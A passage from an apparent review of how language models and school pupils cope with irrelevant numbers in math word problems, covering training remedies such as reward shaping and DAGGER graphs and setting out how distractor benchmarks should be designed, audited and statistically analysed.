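| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
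| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Answer-only reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Answer and source rewards | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

(The averages are harmonic means, which fall sharply when any one score is very low. The 8B model's 6.3 is so low mainly because it scored 0.8 on one set of tool tasks.)

The source reward added about two points for each model. For the two smaller models, the answer-only reward had produced most of the improvement, so a model can become more robust even when only its answers are rewarded. During training, the source reward also steadily reduced the share of traces in which distractors misled the model, which fits Lee and colleagues' explanation of why it works.

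The advantage is less certain in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, adding the source reward lowered one model's score with similar distractors from 27.2% to 25.5% and raised the other two models' scores from 37.8% to 42.3% and from 52.2% to 54.7%. The largest model had scored 55.3% without any remedy.

Fine-tuning lowered the average scores of two of the three models, although it had worked in the PROBLEMATHIC and GSM-DC experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already had. The earlier experiments tested models on the kind of problem they were trained on, so they would not have revealed damage to other skills.

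### Drawing a graph before calculating

DAGGER, a method from Al Nazi and colleagues, replaces the reasoning trace with a graph of quantities. The model lists each quantity, describes how to calculate it and marks any distractors. For the baker's problem, the graph might contain this information.

| Quantity | Value or calculation | Distractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Trays | 5 | No |
| Rolls per tray | 12 | No |
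| Rolls baked | Trays × rolls per tray | No |
| Rolls sold | 38 | No |
| Age of the oven | 8 | Yes |
| Rolls left (the answer) | Rolls baked − rolls sold | No |

A program then starts at the quantity the question asks for and works backwards, calculating only what it needs. It never reaches the oven's age, so the answer is 22. The program guarantees correct arithmetic, but it can't fix the model's mistakes about which quantities are connected. If the model had connected the oven's age to the number of rolls left, the program would have subtracted the age.

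Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on 3,000 graphs that GPT-4.1 wrote, then used reinforcement learning on another 3,000 questions. A graph earned half a point for a valid format, half a point for running successfully and one point for a correct answer. They added no distractors to the training problems, which contained 0.21 on average, compared with 2.7 in the test problems.

These are the results on the larger of their two sets of Bangla problems.

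| Model and method | Clean | With distractors | Drop (points) | Tokens, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary steps | 72.3% | 48.7% | 23.6 | 612 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, no training | 74.2% | 61.1% | 13.1 | 299 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, trained on examples | 76.8% | 65.4% | 11.4 | 324 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, examples then rewards | 78.8% | 66.8% | 12.0 | 356 |
| Qwen 3 8B, long reasoning | 81.1% | 66.9% | 14.2 | 3,534 |

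Asking for a graph produced most of the reduction in the drop, before any training. Training then raised scores on both kinds of problem. The smaller Gemma 3 4B benefited much less, with its drop falling only from 31.9 points with ordinary steps to 27.4 after the full training.

Over both sets of problems, with and without distractors, the trained Gemma 12B model averaged 69.4% with 359 tokens per problem. Qwen 3 8B averaged 71.4% with 3,128 tokens. With the graph, Gemma therefore used 89% fewer tokens and scored two points lower. Gemma is the larger model, so if computation per token is proportional to model size, the reduction in computation is about 83%.

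The researchers also trained models to write graphs without distractor marks. On problems with distractors, the marks raised the 12B model's accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4% and the 4B model's from 39.5% to 42.4%. On problems without distractors, they added at most 0.6 points. Deciding whether a quantity is relevant therefore seems to help in itself.

Leaving the arithmetic to a program is not enough, because the program can still use irrelevant numbers. On the larger set of distractor problems, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% when it wrote graphs, 63.2% with ordinary steps and 49.6% when it wrote programs. The graph method suits arithmetic with one definite answer, but not proofs or much of geometry.

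### How model training compares with teaching

Teaching pupils to judge relevance is the best-supported parallel. No study has shown that it reduces the drop in pupils' accuracy, but DAGGER's comparison with and without marks provides that kind of evidence for models, which makes the approach more promising for pupils too.

Warnings have helped both models and students, but the results are hard to compare. When code-davinci-002 wrote out its steps, irrelevant details lowered its score by 22.6 points, and Shi and colleagues' general instruction recovered 5.4 of them. In the lesson experiments where a warning removed the harm, students were told which details were irrelevant, whereas the model had to identify them itself.

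The parallel with graded practice is only suggestive. Swanson's pupils began with few irrelevant sentences and gradually worked up to more. The GSM-DC model did best when trained with hard distractors throughout, but GSM-DC didn't test an order from light to hard. A child who fails at hard problems may also lose confidence or give up, which isn't a concern for a model.

The training solutions in PROBLEMATHIC explain which numbers are irrelevant, so the effects of practice and explanation are hard to separate, as they were in Swanson's trials.

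DAGGER's graphs resemble the diagrams that pupils use to learn types of problem. The graphs nearly halved the 12B model's drop, while pupils who learned only diagrams in Swanson's 2015 trial scored barely higher than those with ordinary lessons. But that trial didn't measure the drop, and its pupils, unlike the model, had to do the arithmetic themselves. There is no evidence that the small model's difficulty with graphs has the same cause as the difficulties of children with a small working memory.

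### Do models learn to ignore information that matters?

On average, these methods show little sign of lowering models' scores on clean problems, which should happen if models, like pupils, discard too much information. Training on hard distractors left the GSM-DC model's clean score unchanged, and the PROBLEMATHIC models' average changed by less than two points on either set. However, the score of one PROBLEMATHIC model, Mistral 7B, fell from 30.6% to 25.7% on clean problems with several operations. Shi and colleagues' instruction to ignore irrelevant information lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 58.8% on one set of ordinary problems and raised it from 77.6% to 78.7% on another.

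Testing on clean problems may not reveal the fault if a model has learned a superficial way to recognize distractors. When Anantheswaran and colleagues generated their training problems, they required every added number to have a different unit from all the original numbers. A model could therefore learn to discard whichever number has an unusual unit. It would correctly ignore the oven's age, but it would also ignore a price of 2 euros per roll when asked how much the baker earned. The shortcut wouldn't work in GSM-DC, where relevant and irrelevant quantities are of the same kind.

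Errors in the training data are a more direct risk. Anantheswaran and colleagues checked 310 generated problems, a tenth of the total, and found that in 6% the added information made the stored answer wrong. They removed the worst of these, but similar problems probably remained among the unchecked ones. Training on such a problem teaches the model to ignore a number it needs.

*Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a supposedly irrelevant detail that changes a problem's answer. Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. She has $50 and receives $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs another $5. A language model added that her grandparents gave her $2 more for good grades, which reduces the amount she needs to $3. An automatic check caught the mistake, but if the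 problem had entered a training set with the old answer, a model would have earned a reward for ignoring the gift.

The source reward in *Lost in the Noise* partly discourages models from ignoring useful information, because they lose the reward if they leave that information out. Lee and colleagues report that the reward also improved performance when there were no distractors. Another safeguard would be to train models on the same story with different questions, some of which require the oven's age, so that a model can't succeed by always ignoring the age.

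## How should robustness to extraneous information be tested?

The simplest test is to give a solver the same problems with and without a distractor and measure the drop in accuracy. But the extra length may cause some of that drop, and a solver that ignores all added information, relevant or not, would show no drop at all. Testing two more versions of each problem can detect both effects.

### One hundred problems in four versions

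Suppose a tester writes 100 problems, each in four versions. Three versions add a six-word sentence before the question. For the baker's problem, they could look like this.

| Version | Added sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (none) | 22 |
| Filler | The oven is made of steel. | 22 |
| Irrelevant number | The oven is 8 years old. | 22 |
| Relevant number | The baker gave away 8 rolls. | 14 |

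The relevant and irrelevant sentences contain the same number in the same place, so a solver has to understand them to treat them differently. Here are invented scores for two solvers.

| Version | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 90% |
| Filler | 88% | 90% |
| Irrelevant number | 80% | 89% |
| Relevant number | 84% | 31% |

With only the clean and irrelevant-number versions, B would look almost immune to distractors, with a drop of 1 point against A's 12. The filler shows that 4 of A's 12 points come from having another sentence to read, which leaves 8 for the irrelevant number. (The filler is itself a bland literal distractor, so the 8 points measure what the number adds to one.)

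B makes more errors than A when the added number is relevant. A lower score on this version doesn't prove that a solver ignores too much, because the problem now needs an extra subtraction. The tester should therefore count how many wrong answers match the answer to the clean problem, such as 22 for the baker's problem. If 62 of B's 69 errors match, B is usually leaving out the new number. If only 2 of A's 16 errors match, most of A's errors have some other cause.

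A useful single score is the share of problems that a solver gets right in both the irrelevant-number and relevant-number versions. A solver that always uses or always ignores the added number will get one version wrong. B would score at most 31% on this measure, and A at least 64%.

One hundred problems are enough to reveal B's weakness but not to measure A's well. Suppose A solves 11 problems only with the filler and 3 only with the irrelevant number, which produces the 8-point difference. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. With 400 problems and the same proportions, it would do so very rarely.

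The usual error bars can hide this uncertainty because they rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many results roughly follow a bell curve. On small benchmarks, they usually understate the uncertainty dramatically, according to the position paper *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For a model that solves 100 out of 100 problems, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, a better method, puts the model's true accuracy between about 96% and 100%.

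### Problems where the added information matters

Qu and Gomes come close to this four-version design. Besides distractors and neutral filler, they tested problems with one extra clause that requires another calculation. That clause lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 4.0 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 9.8 for Gemma 2 9B. Plausible distractors lowered it far more. The models were evidently not ignoring every added sentence, and their main fault was using information they didn't need.

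A tester can also keep the story the same and change only the question. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, included pairs of problems that differ in this way in SVAMP, an early set of altered school problems. In one story, a school has 542 girls and 387 boys, and 290 more boys join. The number of girls is needed to find how many pupils the school now has, but not to find how many boys. Nothing in the story marks the 542 as surplus, so a solver can't learn to recognize it by its wording or position.

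Patel and colleagues had a good reason to vary the question. When they deleted the questions from two older benchmarks, the best program of the time still gave the expected answer to 78% of the problems in one and 64% in the other. If a program can largely solve a benchmark without the questions, we can't tell from its score whether it can identify the information relevant to a question. Running a new test once without its questions is an easy way to check for this problem.

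### Problems with missing information

A solver should also notice when the problem doesn't contain enough information, as in the sorting task that Low and Over gave to students. Adding a distractor makes this harder. If the baker's problem omits the number of rolls per tray but includes a shelf that holds 8 loaves, a careless solver can calculate 5 × 8 − 38 = 2. Because this answer looks reasonable, the solver may not notice that the number of rolls per tray is missing.

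Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, ran a similar test on four models of 2 to 26 billion parameters. Each question lacked a fact needed to answer it and began with an unsupported statement. In one example, a question about a total in dollars began either "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" or "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". The model replied that the total could not be determined when given the birthplace, but when given the price it multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Across the models, usable statements like the price reduced the likelihood of pointing out that information was missing by 8 to 30 points.

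Accepting the $3 is not clearly an error, as Madiraju acknowledges, because a person who says "given that" usually wants an answer based on that assumption. Testers should therefore tell the solver whether to rely only on facts in the original problem.

A test that uses problems with missing information also needs complete problems, because otherwise a solver could do well by always refusing to answer. On Zheng and colleagues' logic benchmark, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off correctly answered "Unknown" to 92% of the problems where the conclusion could not be determined, but it also answered "Unknown" to 88% of the problems where the conclusion was false.

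Two other benchmarks focus on incomplete problems. For the one in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), researchers removed either the goal or a necessary premise from ordinary problems and checked the results by hand. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) presents 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises and scores other kinds of responses as well as refusal. If the baker's problem omitted the tray size, a good response might be to ask for it or to answer "5 times the number of rolls per tray, minus 38".

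### Were the drops on GSM-Symbolic larger than chance?

The main part of GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems but adds no distractors. Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on these variants than on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) checked these differences with a standard significance test. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. They also compared the models as a group, choosing one from each of seven families because related models tend to make similar errors. The overall decline was just significant when they used the largest model from each family (p = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (p = 0.078).

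The variants may also have been harder because their numbers were larger. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, the ICLR Blogposts version of the post, gives the example of a problem about 62 toys whose template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers of the original size and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. That difference is 4.5 points, compared with the model's total drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. Larger numbers could therefore explain most of the drop, though one template isn't enough to show that they do.

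In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and found that the numbers were larger across the dataset as a whole. Their statistical model gave each of the 100 original problems its own level of difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, and four of those changes were no longer significant once they adjusted for the size of the numbers.

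These results weaken the original claim but do not rule out a decline. A score of 88 on the 100 original problems has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a simple comparison would often miss a real drop of 5 points. Długosz and colleagues also tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

The criticism doesn't extend to problems with irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study. Ivanova and colleagues tested the published GSM-NoOp scores and found a significant drop for every model, so chance is a poor explanation for those drops. The more serious doubt, which the 2026 audit examined, is whether the added statements were really irrelevant.

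### Why ten variants are not ten independent problems

Suppose a tester writes ten variants of the baker's problem, changing the number of trays, the number of rolls and the oven's age. A solver that thinks the oven's age should be subtracted will probably get all ten wrong. The tester has then seen one misunderstanding ten times and learned little about how the solver would handle a problem about trains.

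A standard formula estimates how many independent problems a set of variants is worth:

effective number = (problems × variants) / [1 + (variants − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between a solver's results on two variants of the same problem. Every variant counts as a full observation when r is 0, and extra variants add no information when r is 1.

| Original problems | Variants of each | Total | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
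|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |

With an accuracy of 80%, 1,000 independent problems would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but 182 give one of about 5.8. A tester who treats the variants as independent would therefore report less than half the real uncertainty. The table also shows that more original problems help much more than extra variants. Shi and colleagues' 58,052 problems, for instance, all come from the same 100. (For an accuracy drop, r is the correlation between the drops on two variants, which may be lower.)

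A tester can allow for this by resampling. A program draws at random 100 times from the 100 original problems, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the variants of each problem drawn. It calculates the accuracy drop, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Qu and Gomes calculated their intervals this way, and Długosz and colleagues also resampled whole templates.

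Research on students faces the same issue. Because of it, Hickendorff was unsure that a drop would recur with new problems, even though the drop was large compared with the differences between pupils.

### Who should check the distractors, and how many kinds?

People should do the relevance audit, because a model may call a statement ambiguous whenever the statement misleads it. But people can be too strict or too lenient. In the audit for Al Nazi and colleagues' Bangla benchmark, 98% of the problems passed. In the 2026 replication of GSM-NoOp, GPT-5.5 accepted only 12% of the statements. The distractors were different, but the standards probably were too. At least two people should therefore judge each statement by a written rule, and the tester should report how often they agreed.

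The auditors should see the clean and distractor versions side by side, with no time limit. They should judge whether the correct answer has changed, not whether someone might get it wrong, because removing every sentence that might mislead a hurried reader would leave the test with no useful distractors.

A test also needs distractors of several kinds and in varying numbers. A model that ignores the oven's age may still add another bakery's rolls, and one that handles a single distractor may fail with 15. The position should vary too. In GSM-IC, for example, the distractor is always the last sentence before the question, so a program that deleted that sentence would score as well as it does on the clean problems. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the statements.

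Every model in the test should also be given filler of the same length as the distractors. Zheng and colleagues ran this length control on only one model, and other models may react differently to longer text.

### Why test people, and why count tokens?

Testing people on the same problems as models shows how hard the distractors are. If adults lose 15 points, a model's loss of 12 hardly suggests a weakness specific to models. People also make arithmetic mistakes or miscopy numbers, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, so a solver can understand a problem and still get some of its variants wrong.

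Each person should see only one version of a problem, so the tester needs four counterbalanced booklets, each with a different version of every problem. A child could do 20 problems, five in each version, instead of all 100. People who audited the test should not take it.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much effort an answer took. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99.0% of the problems and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort solved 97.4%, but Gemini used an average of 12,468 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 only 2,732. Similarly, a model given distractors may keep its score by writing much more. Token counts measure this extra effort in models, and time is the equivalent measure for students.

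Finally, researchers should release the problems and each solver's individual answers. Ivanova and colleagues had only total scores for GSM-Symbolic, so they couldn't compare results problem by problem. However, public problems may end up in the training data of later models. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some original problems private and generating new variants with numbers of the same size.

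### Which published tests meet these requirements?

Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* and concluded that few are rigorous. The main distractor tests all use paired problems, but each lacks something important.

| Test | Check by people | Equal-length filler | Distractors | Added information that matters | Time or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
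| GSM-IC | Yes | No | One at a time, several types | No | No |
| GSM-NoOp | None reported | No | One | Yes, in a companion set | No |
| Qu and Gomes | Sample | Yes | One | Yes | No |
| Al Nazi and colleagues | Yes | No | Three types | No | Tokens |
| Zheng and colleagues | 50 problems | One model | 0 to 20 | No | Both |

Of these five, only Zheng and colleagues' test includes problems whose answers can't be determined from the information given. A theorem prover checked all of their problems, so the small human check matters less than it would for everyday word problems. None of the five has a human comparison group. Nikolaiev and colleagues did give students and models the same problems, but they used only 25 original problems and no filler of matched length.

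The problems Qu and Gomes released are the best starting point for a better test because they already include clean, filler, distractor and extra-step versions. The most useful additions would be more original problems, versions with missing information, and a group of students. The existing distractors also all need to be checked.
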